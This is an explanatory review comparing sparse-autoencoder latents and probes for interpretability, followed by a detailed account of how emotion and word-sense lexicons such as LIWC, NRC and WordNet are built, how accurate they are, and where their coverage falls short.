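Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained several methods on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 features and tested them on combinations of features left out of training. The methods included autoencoders and sparse coding, which searches slowly for the best sparse values. When given the true directions, sparse coding classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly, whatever the number of features. When it also had to learn the directions, it reached 92% with up to 500 features, against 83% for a linear probe, but it was less accurate than the probe with many more features. Autoencoder latents had no consistent advantage over raw activations at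 any number of features.

To test whether the encoder or the learned dictionary caused the autoencoders' poor results, the researchers kept the autoencoders' directions and replaced only the encoder with the slow search. This hardly improved the recovery of the features, because many of the directions were wrong. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, classifiers on autoencoder latents trailed the linear probe however much data they had, whereas sparse coding learned nearly the right features from about a thousand examples.

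The paper proposes keeping sparse coding and looking for ways to learn better directions at large scale. Its method had a small lead on eight text-classification tasks with real models. For Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.79% with sparse coding, 95.62% with an ordinary probe and 94.63% with a TopK autoencoder. For Pythia-70M, sparse coding again led the probe by 0.17 percentage points, and the autoencoder tied with the probe. These tasks do not hold out any combinations, and neither does any public benchmark for natural text. The results show that the method is practical on real activations, but the evidence that it handles new combinations better comes from artificial data.

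### Readable and causally used

A property that a probe can read need not drive the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and ranked latents in two ways, by how closely their directions match the probe's and by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer is to them. The top 100 on the two lists had only 12 latents in common. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, while removing latents that ranked high only on the probe's list changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Latents have also given mixed results in steering, which means changing a model's activations to bring a concept into its output. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, with autoencoders far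 behind. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language. Adding a difference of average activations scored 84.5, and the same method applied to latents scored 42.3, although Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the two scores come from different layers. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) steered with latents almost as well as fine-tuning had in AxBench. They used tagged posts from Stack Exchange forums to choose and label latents, and tuned the strength separately for each. Prompting still did better, and they steered only towards concepts for which they had already found a good latent, so someone who needs a particular concept may not find a latent for it.

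### Finding concepts that nobody has named

In all these comparisons except the last, the researchers chose the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this explains most of the poor results. To detect or steer towards a known concept, researchers can collect examples of it or mention it in a prompt, without an autoencoder. But a probe cannot list the concepts that might answer an open question, such as what makes readers click on a headline, because it must be trained on labels for a known concept. An autoencoder's learned dictionary supplies thousands of candidate concepts without labels.

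Their best example from inside a language model concerns rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, a latent for words that rhyme with "it" and another for "rabbit", which ended up as the line's last word, were already active. This suggested that the model chooses the rhyme in advance, and experiments that changed the activations confirmed it. A probe for "rabbit" could have detected the same thing, but only if someone had thought to train one.

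Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. If a latent suggests that surprise makes headlines popular, researchers can label the headlines for surprise and test the idea without using the latent again. A latent that misses a third of the surprising headlines would be a poor detector, but it could still lead researchers to the right hypothesis.

The study of 113 tasks partly tests this argument, because Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to look for faults in their datasets. One dataset, CoLA, contains sentences that people labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that fires on ungrammatical text often fired on sentences labelled grammatical, and many of these turned out to be ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels.

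On test sentences with wrong labels, the latent was more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the original labels, perhaps because the probe had learned some of the annotators' mistakes. The two were about equally accurate over all test sentences, so the latent must have done worse than the probe where the labels were right. The ordinary probe could also help identify wrong labels, since most of the sentences it classified as ungrammatical, but which were labeled grammatical, were in fact ungrammatical.

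This result weakens the claim that such discoveries require autoencoders, but it supports the more modest claim that latents can help researchers notice a problem, since the researchers tried the ordinary probe only after a latent had shown them what to look for. Latents are also practical for searching because public catalogues already provide descriptions and example texts for many of them, and because a set of latents can suggest several separate properties, while one probe gives a single direction that may mix them.

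Using latents to discover concepts has risks, however. The best latent for recognising places in Italy had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone who trusted that description would have been wrong about what the latent detects. The search can also miss rare concepts, which often have no latent of their own.

The division between known and unknown concepts also doesn't fit every result. Jørgensen and Hansen had some success with known concepts, and latents did well in the toxicity study, though against a weak baseline. Peng and colleagues accept that latents may become competitive in such tasks.

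Sparse autoencoders work best as a first step, suggesting a pattern that a simpler method can then check. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, one latent separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on full stops. This led Kantamneni and colleagues to look at how the texts ended. AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts more often ended in a space, which anyone could confirm by counting the final characters.

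## How are explicit lexicon features built, and in what sense are they exact?

Anyone can check whether a text ends in a full stop, because the rule depends only on characters. For a category such as negative emotion, people first have to decide which words belong, and they often disagree. A program then counts the listed words the same way in every text, even where a word doesn't have the meaning the list's makers intended.

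### Who decides which words belong

The table compares six widely used lexicons.

| Lexicon | What an entry records | Who decides | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Inquirer | The categories of a word | Judges picked by the makers | 11,788 words, 182 categories |
| LIWC-22 | The categories of a word, word stem or phrase | A panel of judges, with statistical checks | More than 12,000 entries |
| WordNet | A set of words that share a sense, with links to other sets | Lexicographers | About 117,000 sets |
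| FrameNet | A word sense and the kind of situation it describes | Lexicographers, from example sentences | About 1,200 situations, 13,000 word senses |
| NRC Emotion Lexicon | Yes or no for eight emotions and for positive and negative | Crowd workers, five asked per sense | 14,182 words |
| NRC VAD Lexicon v2 | Three ratings between −1 and 1 | Crowd workers, about eight per term | 55,001 words and phrases |

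The General Inquirer dates from the 1960s. Its released version combines the categories of a Harvard dictionary with those of two other schemes, according to sentibank's programming guide, *General Inquirer*. In *Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon*, Mohammad and Turney (2013) tested whether untrained people would agree with the General Inquirer's original judges. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small tasks, to rate about 7,000 of the entries again. The workers rated 83% of the negative words as negative and only 1% as positive, and they agreed about as well on the positive words. But they rated 30% of the words that the General Inquirer treats as neither as positive, and 12% as negative, so the disagreement is mostly about whether a word is positive or negative at all.

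LIWC's makers also use a small panel of judges, and keep a word in a category if most of them think it fits. The makers then drop words that are very rare, or whose frequency doesn't rise and fall with that of the category's other words. These checks can catch a word that doesn't fit the pattern across many texts, but they don't test whether a word has the intended meaning in a particular sentence.

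WordNet lists senses instead of psychological categories. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that share a sense, such as the nouns "boarder", "lodger" and "roomer" (Hirst, 2003). Links between synsets record relations such as "is a kind of". A program can follow these links from "fury" to "anger" and on to "emotion", so "is a kind of emotion" can be a feature even if nobody has written a separate list for it.

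WordNet-Affect is an emotion lexicon built from WordNet in a similar way. It starts with a few words for each emotion and gives all their synonyms the same label. Mohammad and Turney's crowd workers linked 94% of its sadness words with sadness, but only 66% of its surprise words with surprise. They did not link "gravel" with anger. The word probably entered the anger list through its rare verb sense, "to annoy".

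FrameNet groups word senses by the kind of situation they describe, called a frame. Each frame has named roles. In "She hates hospitals", "she" fills the role of the person with the feeling, and "hospitals" fills the role of what the feeling is about. A frame can contain opposites, such as "love" and "hate", so a researcher who wants a feature for negative emotion still has to separate them.

WordNet and FrameNet rely on the judgement of lexicographers rather than votes by independent raters. That judgement makes the entries careful, but it does not settle how many senses a word has. Kilgarriff, in *I don't believe in word senses*, calls senses "very slippery entities" and describes ways a word's meaning can depart from its core. If senses shade into one another, a numbered list separates them more sharply than the language does.

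### What the raters agreed on

The NRC lexicons come from Canada's National Research Council. Mohammad and Turney built the first version of the Emotion Lexicon in four steps:

1. A worker saw a word, such as "startle", and picked the closest in meaning of four others. The correct answer, "shake", also indicated which sense to rate.
2. The worker rated how strongly the word was associated with each of eight emotions, and how positive and negative it was, on four-point scales.
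3. The researchers discarded answers with the wrong word choice. They also removed workers who often chose wrongly or whose agreement with the majority was unusual.
4. They merged "none" with "weak" and "moderate" with "strong", and let the majority decide.

Of 10,170 word senses, 8,883 had at least three valid answers. The ratings cost about $2,100. The lexicon has since grown, and the NRC's download page lists about 25,000 senses for the 14,182 words.

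All the workers agreed in 61% of cases, yet the average kappa was only 0.29. It was highest for anger and sadness, at 0.39, and lowest for anticipation, at 0.14. The two results are compatible because most words have no connection with any given emotion. If every word had five answers, the published figures imply that two workers agreed about 81% of the time. But two people who each chose "associated" at random for 16% of words would already agree in 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of cases. Kappa measures the improvement over chance as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

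κ = (0.81 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73) ≈ 0.3

Kappa was 0.62 for "negative", higher than for any single emotion. The ratings behind a score for negative words are therefore more reliable than those behind a score for anticipation, although the program computes both scores exactly.

The wording of the question also affected agreement. In a pilot, unanimous answers rose from 56% to 61% when Mohammad and Turney asked which emotions a word is associated with instead of which it evokes. They suspect that "evokes" leads people to think of their own experiences. The published lexicon therefore records common associations, which can differ from what a writer or reader feels.

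The VAD lexicon rates words for valence (how pleasant a word's associations are), arousal (how excited or calm) and dominance (how powerful or weak), instead of assigning them to yes-or-no categories. Mohammad (2025), in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, asked for nine raters per new term and discarded those who got more than a fifth of the control questions wrong. To test reliability, he repeatedly split the raters into halves and correlated the two halves' average ratings, which gave 0.99 for valence, 0.98 for arousal and 0.96 for dominance.

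A second group of similar raters would therefore probably produce nearly the same lexicon. However, these are correlations between averages, so they aren't comparable with a kappa for individual answers. The instructions also encouraged agreement by asking raters to consider a word's predominant sense and choose the answer that most English speakers would accept. About 95% of the raters lived in the United States. No rater saw the word in a text that somebody wanted to analyse.

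Language models can now produce such ratings too. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) describes using ChatGPT-4o to estimate valence and arousal for a list of phrases. The researchers chose the model's instructions by testing them on 13,914 words that people had already rated. If the estimates are published as a fixed list, anyone can look them up as in any other lexicon. Because this procedure uses human ratings as the standard, it can extend a lexicon but can't show that the original raters were right.

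### From a list to a score

For a word list, the score is a simple percentage:

category score = 100 × matched tokens / all tokens

*FACET* (2026), which estimates personality traits from people's life stories, uses the NRC Emotion Lexicon in this way. It divides each category's count by the number of words in the transcript, which gives ten numbers per person. For a lexicon of ratings, each word counts in proportion to its rating:

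text score = Σ (share of tokens that are word w) × (rating of w)

*Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) applies this formula to posts on Twitter and Weibo.

Suppose a negative emotion list contains "bad", "blue", "cancer" and "sad", and a nurse writes this note of 20 words:

"Sleep not bad this week. She takes blue tablets and kept her cancer screening appointment. Still sad about her brother."

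| Matched word | Use in the note | Expresses negative emotion? |
|---|---|---|
| bad | Negated, so sleep was acceptable | No |
| blue | A colour | No |
| cancer | Part of the name of a medical test | No |
| sad | The patient's grief or worry | Yes |

The score is 4/20, or 20%, but a person counting only words that express negative emotion in context would get 1/20, or 5%. The feature's precision on this note is 25% and its recall is 100%. The program still applied its matching rule correctly.

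A lexicon of ratings avoids one of these errors if its raters thought of "blue" mainly as a colour and so rated it neutral. With invented ratings of −0.7 for "bad", −0.9 for "cancer", −0.8 for "sad" and 0 for everything else, the note's score is −2.4/20, or −0.12. If only "sad" counted, the score would be −0.04. The ratings distinguish strong words from weak ones, but each word has the same rating however it is used.

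Each error can be fixed, but each fix has a drawback. An entry for the phrase "not bad" would fix the first match. A general rule that cancels any match shortly after "not" would also fix it, but would wrongly cancel "bad" in "not just bad but terrible". Deleting "blue" from the lexicon would miss "feeling blue", and labelling parts of speech would not help, because "blue" is an adjective in both senses. Deleting "cancer" may suit screening notes but not a diary about fear of the disease.

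A lexicon could in principle handle ambiguous words by listing word senses, so that it includes only the sad sense of "blue". But a program would then have to choose a sense for every occurrence of the word. If it uses a trained statistical model, people can still read the definition of the category but can no longer work out by hand whether the feature fires. FrameNet has the same problem, because a program first has to decide which frame a word belongs to in its sentence.

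### How often matches are right

Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Right Words*, measured the precision of an older LIWC version on Facebook. Three judges read 1,000 posts, each containing a word from the positive or negative emotion list, and judged whether the word contributed to that emotion in its sentence. The majority said it did for about 68% of the positive matches and 73% of the negative ones, a difference that sampling error could explain.

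The table compares the overall result with two tests on posts from online support groups for people with breast cancer. Schwartz and colleagues report the earlier test, by Bantum and Owen (2009), and *Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors* reports the later one.

| Test | Emotion words tested | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bantum and Owen, 2009 | Positive and negative | 31% | 88% |
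| Schwartz and colleagues, 2013 | Positive and negative | 70% | Not measured |
| *Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors*, 2020 | Negative | 37% | 81% |

The higher precision on Facebook does not show that LIWC works better there, because the standard was looser than in the 2020 test. Schwartz and colleagues counted a match as correct if the word contributed at all, so "happy" in "Happy New Year" counted as positive emotion. Even this standard was hard to apply. The three Facebook judges all agreed on 74% of the posts, compared with 34% expected by chance, which gives an agreement of about 0.61 after the same correction as before.

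Schwartz and colleagues also had an annotator classify 100 wrong matches. The published counts add up to 104, so the shares are approximate:

| Cause | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sense | 38 | "Living" in a music video, with no sense of being alive |
| Wrong part of speech | 15 | "Play" as a theatre performance |
| Negation | 16 | "Don't be afraid to fail" |
| A wish for the emotion | 6 | Wishing that everyone could be happy |
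| Word stem | 5 | "Numb*", which also matches "number" |
| Other | 24 | Sarcasm, or a post in another language |

About 30% of all matches were wrong, so ambiguous words caused errors in roughly 15% of all matches and direct negation in only about 5%. A rule for "not" would therefore leave most of the errors. Schwartz and colleagues instead removed words that often occur in more than one sense or part of speech, using texts in which people had already labelled the senses. This raised precision but lowered recall, a trade-off they considered acceptable for collections of millions of posts.

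Other errors depend on the subject of the text. Zad, Jimenez and Finlayson (2021), in *Hell Hath No Fury?*, give the example of "shot", which might suggest joy in a sports report but fear in a medical text about injections. A general lexicon has to use the same entry for both texts.

Averaging over many texts reduces errors that fall equally on all of them, but not errors that arise because the groups being compared use a word differently. If one clinic screens for cancer and another treats teeth, the word "cancer" will make the first clinic's notes look sadder however many notes a researcher collects. Even when words are counted correctly, the interpretation of a count may not carry over to new settings. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026) reviews research on depression and notes that the direction and stability of word-based markers of depression, such as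 "I" and negative emotion words, vary with the genre, the sample and how researchers obtained the text.

### Reproducing, tracing and correcting a score

A lexicon score is easy to reproduce because two people with the same text, word list and rules for splitting text into words must get the same number. In *FACET*, the LIWC scores came with the dataset, while the researchers computed the NRC scores themselves. Someone with the transcripts could recompute the NRC scores from the public list but would need LIWC's software to check the LIWC scores. Recomputing a score also reproduces any errors in it, and Hunter and Grant's *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective for the analysis of large online* discusses a tension between this kind of reliability and validity.

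The score is also easy to trace. If a negative emotion score of 20% seems too high for the nurse's note, a reader can check the four matched words that account for all of it and see that three lexicon entries caused the problem. The reader doesn't have to guess a label from examples, as with a latent.

Outsiders can correct the entries, as Zad and colleagues did for the NRC Emotion Lexicon. They found that it linked "mosque" with anger and "lesbian" with disgust and sadness. It also did not record parts of speech, so it linked "console" with sadness without distinguishing the verb, which the link suits better, from the piece of furniture. They guessed that this omission affected about a third of the entries with an emotion.

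The researchers began with the 4,463 words with at least one emotion and looked up each word's possible parts of speech in WordNet, which gave 6,166 pairs. They automatically checked WordNet and WordNet-Affect for evidence of emotion. Two of them then examined every pair by hand, and 2,480 pairs ended up with no emotion. Their agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.93, but they had developed the guidelines together over several rounds and had already described most of the mistakes they were looking for.

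To test the corrections, they ran an existing emotion detector on fairy-tale sentences that annotators had fully agreed on, using six of the eight emotions.

| Version of the lexicon | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original entries with parts of speech | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| After the automatic check | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| After the manual check | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

The corrections helped, and the automatic check alone produced about half the gain. But when the corrected version assigned an emotion, it was still wrong nearly half the time, so most of the difficulty probably comes from how the detector uses words in context.

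Some of the corrections also change the definition of the feature. Zad and colleagues list the link between "biopsy" and fear among the simple errors, but the crowd workers had answered a question about association, and many people do associate biopsies with fear. The link is wrong only if the lexicon should record the emotion the word itself expresses. Because the entries and the original question are public, readers can see this disagreement and choose the definition that suits their purpose.

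Once a lexicon has been corrected, researchers need to keep track of which version they used. ELRA, a distributor of language data, lists the revised lexicon separately from the original, so two researchers who both report "NRC" scores may have used different rules. The choice of version can also matter outside research. *Best Practices in the Creation and Use of Emotion Lexicons* (Mohammad, 2022) warns that incorrect use of such lexicons can lead to inferences that directly harm people. For example, if every mention of a mosque counts as anger, ordinary messages from Muslims about their mosque will look angrier than similar messages about a church.

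### Are specified features more exact?

A public word list is more exact than a latent in the sense that its rule is fully known. The advantage is smaller for LIWC-22, whose users cannot inspect the built-in list, and for any feature that depends on a trained program to choose word senses.

If "exact" means agreeing with human judgement, how exact a lexicon feature is depends on the property. A list can be perfect for words that start with S and nearly perfect for first-person pronouns, since "I" nearly always refers to the speaker or writer. LIWC's rule for negative emotion is just as definite, which makes its errors easier to find, but most of its matches in the support group posts were wrong.

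A lexicon score provides no evidence about the third sense, whether a model uses the feature. Replacing "blue tablets" with "white tablets" lowers the score of the nurse's note from 20% to 15%, but someone would have to run a language model on both versions to find out whether the change affects its assessment of the patient's mood.

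## What do explicit lexicons leave out?

The list of negative emotion words included the only such word in the nurse's note, so recall was perfect. But the nurse could have recorded the same grief in any of the ways below, which the list might miss.

| Type of gap | What the nurse writes | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted word | "Still despondent about her brother" | An entry for "despondent" |
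| New word or spelling | "Still saaad about her brother" | Rules for variant spellings, and regular updates |
| Unlisted sense | "Still gutted about her brother", when the list has "gutted" only for fish | An entry for the sense, and a program that can tell the senses apart |
| Multiword expression | "Still out of sorts over her brother" | An entry for the phrase in each of its forms |
| Another language | "Sigue triste por su hermano" | A Spanish list |
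| Property of the whole passage | "She still lays a place for her brother at dinner" | No entry for a single word |

A lexicon can also lack a whole category. *Empath* (Fast, Chen and Bernstein, 2016) reports that LIWC at the time had about 40 categories for topics and emotions, but none for violence or social media. Many of the categories it did have contained fewer than 100 words.

### Why word coverage misleads

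The simplest measure of a lexicon's coverage is the share of running text that has an entry, counting every occurrence of every word. This share can be high even when most of the vocabulary is missing, because a few words make up most of any text. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is its rank in order of frequency. If a vocabulary of 50,000 words follows the law exactly, the n most frequent words cover this share of the text:

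coverage(n) = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50,000)

For n = 5,000 the two sums are 9.09 and 11.40, so the coverage is 80%, although 90% of the vocabulary has no entry.

| Words with an entry | Share of the vocabulary | Share of running text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 46% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 86% |
| 20,000 | 40% | 92% |
| 50,000 | 100% | 100% |

Each doubling of the list adds about six percentage points of coverage but takes twice as many new entries as the one before. LIWC has roughly doubled, from 6,400 entries in an earlier version (*You've Changed*, 2025) to more than 12,000 in LIWC-22. If these were the most frequent words of the idealised vocabulary, coverage would have risen only from 82% to 87%. The real figures will differ because some LIWC entries are stems that match many words, and because its makers choose words for their categories, not their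 frequency.

Like the concepts that learned dictionaries miss, the words that lexicons miss are mostly rare, and rare words tend to be informative. In information theory, a word with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. The most frequent word in the idealised vocabulary carries 3.5 bits, and word number 5,000 carries 15.8. By this measure, the missing fifth of the text carries about 32% of the information. The calculation ignores context and meaning, but a rare word can also be central to what a sentence means. In "The scan showed that he has a glioblastoma", a list of common words could cover seven of the eight words and miss "glioblastoma", the word for the brain tumour.

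High coverage is also weak evidence about any one category, because most of the covered words are ones like "the" and "that". LIWC's emotion categories covered only 6.1% of the words in the breast cancer posts.

Word frequencies within a category are just as uneven. LIWC's *Dictionary Workbench*, a guide to building custom word lists, warns that a few words often determine a category's average while most of its words go unused. Leaving out a rare word therefore hardly affects the average over thousands of texts, but it can decide the score of a single short text. Mohammad (2025), in *Breaking Bad*, advises against drawing any conclusion about a single sentence from the ratings of its words.

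### Missing words and missing senses

*Breaking Bad* describes the second version of the NRC VAD Lexicon. The first version, from 2018, had 19,971 entries but none for "quarantine", "lockdown", "deepfake" or "gaslighting", which have since become more common. The second has about 55,000. Mohammad chose the new single words from a survey of 62,000 words, keeping those that at least 70% of people knew. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it tends to exclude the technical terms that matter in medical or legal texts.

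Unlisted senses are harder to notice than unlisted words, because the word itself is in the lexicon. *Detection of Non-recorded Word Senses in English and Swedish* (Lautenschlager, Hengchen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes old senses that a dictionary's makers left out from new ones that arose later. WordNet records only recent senses, so it will miss many meanings in a nineteenth-century novel. The main contemporary Swedish dictionary goes back to 1521 and should do better on old texts, although it has fewer senses (68,000, against WordNet's 117,000 sets of synonyms).

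Slang exposes the same weakness in present-day English. *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026) needed both the standard and the slang senses of a set of words. WordNet lacked some of the slang senses. English WordNet 2020 also lacked some, although it had added about 3,000 sets of synonyms, including slang and new words, as did BabelNet, a larger resource that combines WordNet with Wikipedia. The researchers had to build their own inventory from the Oxford English Dictionary and three slang dictionaries.

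*That's sick dude!* (2014) gives a rough indication of how many new word senses WordNet misses. Its method compared which words appeared near a given word in digitised books from different periods, and reported a new sense when a new group of related words appeared. The evaluation confirmed 44% of the new senses using WordNet. The other 56% are not all gaps in WordNet, because the method could also mistake a change of topic for a new sense.

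Lautenschlager and colleagues use a similar idea to help lexicographers. A trained model turns each recorded sense into a vector, using its definition or example sentences, and does the same for a new use of the word. If no recorded sense is similar enough, the program flags the use as possibly unrecorded. This method found considerably more unrecorded senses than reading a random sample of sentences. Someone still has to decide whether each flagged use deserves an entry.

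### Phrases and other languages

*Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* cites research finding that about half of utterances consist of multiword expressions. The emotion an expression conveys does not always follow from the emotion of its words. Mohammad sorted 8,330 two-word expressions by how positive or negative each word was rated, using seven levels per word, for 49 combinations. More positive words generally made more positive phrases, but the combination that produced the most strongly negative phrases was two neutral words. A program that looks up one word at a time would score all of those phrases as neutral.

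Phrases also vary in form. "Wash yourself", "washing oneself" and "washed themselves" are the same expression, but a lexicon that matches exact wording needs an entry for each. When the researchers looked for 525 of the most frequent English idioms in a list of about 63,000 expressions, they found 486 with the same wording. The list had some of the other 39 in slightly different wording, such as "blind spot" instead of "a blind spot".

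Outside English, the gaps are much larger. Buechel, Rücker and Hahn knew of valence, arousal and dominance lexicons in only 15 languages when they published *Learning and Evaluating Emotion Lexicons for 91 Languages* in 2020. Some emotion lexicons had just a few hundred entries. Even large ones leave out much of the vocabulary in languages with long compounds or many forms of each word, such as German, Turkish and Finnish. The Finnish word for sorrow is "suru", but "in my sorrow" is the single word "surussani", which an exact match for "suru" would miss.

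The NRC VAD Lexicon comes with automatic translations into more than 100 languages, but these still omit many African languages and local languages of Indonesia. *Zero-shot Sentiment Analysis in Low-Resource Languages Using a Multilingual Sentiment Lexicon* (2024) filled part of this gap using PanLex, a database that links translations across many languages. It added 20,000 words in 15 languages, or about 1,300 per language, which is 7% of the number in the English original. PanLex had nothing for Madurese, one of the Indonesian languages.

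### What widening a lexicon by hand costs

For the second VAD lexicon, Mohammad collected ratings for 35,162 new words and phrases. Each received about eight usable ratings on each of the three scales, for a total of roughly 840,000. Adding a property requires new ratings for the same entries. For example, Mohammad's *From Trial by Fire to Sleep like a Baby* presents separate anxiety ratings for more than 20,000 phrases.

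Expert work is slower still. If one lexicographer took ten minutes to define each of WordNet's 117,000 sets of synonyms, the job would take 19,500 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. Each entry could take much longer, since lexicographers also have to find the senses and decide where one ends and the next begins.

A finished list goes out of date because words gain new associations, but their entries stay the same until someone revises them. Mohammad's *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons* dates the current NRC Emotion Lexicon to 2010, and researchers still apply it to new texts. For specialist fields, Mohammad recommends changing or removing the entries for words that are mainly used there in an unusual sense.

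### Expanding a list with word vectors

*Empath* shows how a program can do most of this work without giving up a readable list. Fast and colleagues trained word vectors on 1.8 billion words of amateur fiction, which they chose because it describes emotions and physical scenes explicitly. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. To build a category, Empath takes these steps:

1. A researcher supplies a few seed words, such as "facebook" and "twitter" for social media.
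2. The program adds up the vectors of the seed words and of the category's name.
3. It proposes the words whose vectors are most similar to the sum, such as "instagram" and "selfie".
4. Three crowd workers rate each proposal, and the word stays if at least two of them think it is at least weakly related to the category.

Step 3 saves money because workers rate only the proposed words. Workers received 14 cents for a batch of 20 words, so having three people rate 5,000 words for one category would cost 250 × 3 × $0.14 = $105, or $21,000 for 200 categories. Rating 200 proposed words per category costs $4.20, or $840 in all. Workers accepted 96% of the proposed words by majority vote, so the proposals were good enough for this to work.

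That figure is high partly because "weakly related" is a lenient standard. With a stricter one, the workers removed many more words, which raised precision but lowered recall so much that the category scores agreed less with LIWC's. Even the lenient standard led to some questionable removals, such as "semester" from the work category, where LIWC includes it.

Empath's scores had an average correlation of 0.906 with LIWC's across 12 shared categories and about 3,500 documents. The NRC Emotion Lexicon and the General Inquirer reached 0.899 and 0.876 on the categories they share with LIWC. However, Fast and colleagues chose the seed words for this test to approximate LIWC's categories, and two lexicons can agree because they contain the same errors. If both count "cancer" as negative, both will wrongly score the name of a cancer screening appointment as negative. The comparison also covers only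 categories that LIWC already had, so it provides little evidence about Empath's new categories, which are the main reason to use it.

The result depends on the seed words and training text. Without the seed word "kill", the death category lost words such as "war" and "murder", and its correlation with LIWC fell to 0.82. Vectors trained on Google News gave an average correlation of only 0.84. Still, anyone can read the finished list and delete a bad entry, so a lexicon expanded this way is as easy to inspect as a handmade one.

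Buechel and colleagues used word vectors to extend ratings to other languages. They translated an English lexicon of about 14,000 words, copied the ratings, and trained a model to predict a word's ratings from its vector in the new language. The model could then rate words that had no counterpart in the English list. In their example, the German "Sonnenschein" gets its rating mainly through the translation of "sunshine", while "Erdbeben" (earthquake) depends on the model's prediction. This produced more than 100,000 entries in each of 91 languages. In 12 languages with human ratings for comparison, the method did about as well as the best single-language methods. It adds many missing words, but it still gives each word only one set of ratings, even when the word has several senses.

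### Expanding a list with language models

*Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* provides GPT-4o's ratings of 126,397 words and 63,680 expressions. For valence, GPT-4o's ratings of single words correlated at 0.87 to 0.93 with three sets of human ratings, which correlated at 0.86 to 0.92 with one another. For arousal, human ratings correlated less with one another (0.54 to 0.68), and GPT-4o's correlated with them at 0.56 to 0.81. By this measure, the model is about as good a source of ratings as another group of people.

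Predicted concreteness ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings across all the phrases, but only 0.56 for the 486 frequent idioms, which are the phrases that most need their own lexicon entries. Part of the drop arises because most idioms are abstract, so their ratings vary little.

Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, tested a language model's ratings of how familiar English words are. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings, which rose to 0.9 after further training on some of the human ratings. They still recommend using such ratings only to supplement human ones, and only after checking them against human ratings of several thousand words. A model may also have seen published ratings during training, in which case a high correlation on those words does not show that it can rate new ones.

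When a language model writes a lexicon, anyone can look up the published ratings, but nobody can reconstruct why the model gave a phrase a particular number. Conde and colleagues point out that the same is true of human raters. Unlike a human rater's answer, however, a model's answer is only an estimate of human judgement. Commercial models also change or disappear, so researchers need to preserve the list itself, not just the instructions for making it. GPT-4o's estimates, for example, shifted slightly between its May and August 2024 versions.

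Writing whole dictionary entries is harder than rating words. *Towards Automated Lexicography* (2026) found that models list more senses than the reference dictionary does, which gives high recall but relatively low precision. The task is harder still in languages with little text to learn from. *Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites GUIDE, a system that predicts an average of 2,400 dictionary entries with about 60% accuracy. Roughly 960 of them would be wrong, and someone who knows the language would have to find them.

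### When more entries make the results worse

Expanding a lexicon can raise recall but lower precision. Per 10,000 words of the breast cancer posts, LIWC counted 195 as negative emotion, of which 73 were correct, and missed another 17. Suppose an expanded list finds ten of those 17 but also wrongly counts 40 others. Recall would rise from 81% to 92%, and precision would fall from 37% to 34%. A new entry may look reasonable on the list and still be wrong most of the time in these posts.

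*Coverage Governs Accuracy* (2026) measured a similar trade-off in recognising printed words in Manchu, a language with few digital resources. The recogniser turns an image of a word into text and uses a word list to restrict the possible answers. The researchers compared an existing dictionary with a list that also contained automatically generated word forms, and tried a fallback that ignores the list when the word does not seem to be on it.

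| | Dictionary | Expanded list |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the test images that the list covers | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Correct, when every answer must be on the list | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| Correct, with the fallback | 86.0% | 82.1% |

Expanding the list helped a little when it was the only resource, but the small dictionary with the fallback was better than either version of the large list. On words that the dictionary already covered almost completely, the largest list lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 81.5%, because most of its additions could only be wrong alternatives to the right answers. When the researchers added the most frequent forms first, precision fell by three to four points for every tenfold increase in size. Random additions lowered it about half as much, perhaps because they look less like real words.

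These numbers do not apply to emotion lexicons, where a new entry adds matches rather than competing answers. But the case for stopping early is similar, because by Zipf's law later entries cover less and less text, while each can still introduce errors.

### What no entry can capture

Some properties would be missing even from a perfect list of every word in every sense. A lexicon score depends only on how often each entry occurs, so two texts with the same words in a different order always get the same score:

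- "The council closed the bridge because traffic fell."
- "Traffic fell because the council closed the bridge."

The fall in traffic is the reason in the first sentence and the consequence in the second. An entry for "because" can show that a sentence gives a reason, but no set of ratings for its words can show which part is the reason. The same problem arises in code. If a program should subtract a discount from a price, `price - discount` is correct and `discount - price` is a bug, though both contain the same symbols.

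Adding phrases to a lexicon captures some information about word order, but the number of possible phrases grows quickly with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word sequences. Most of these never occur, but even a lexicon containing all those that do can miss an argument's structure, because the words that determine it can be far apart.

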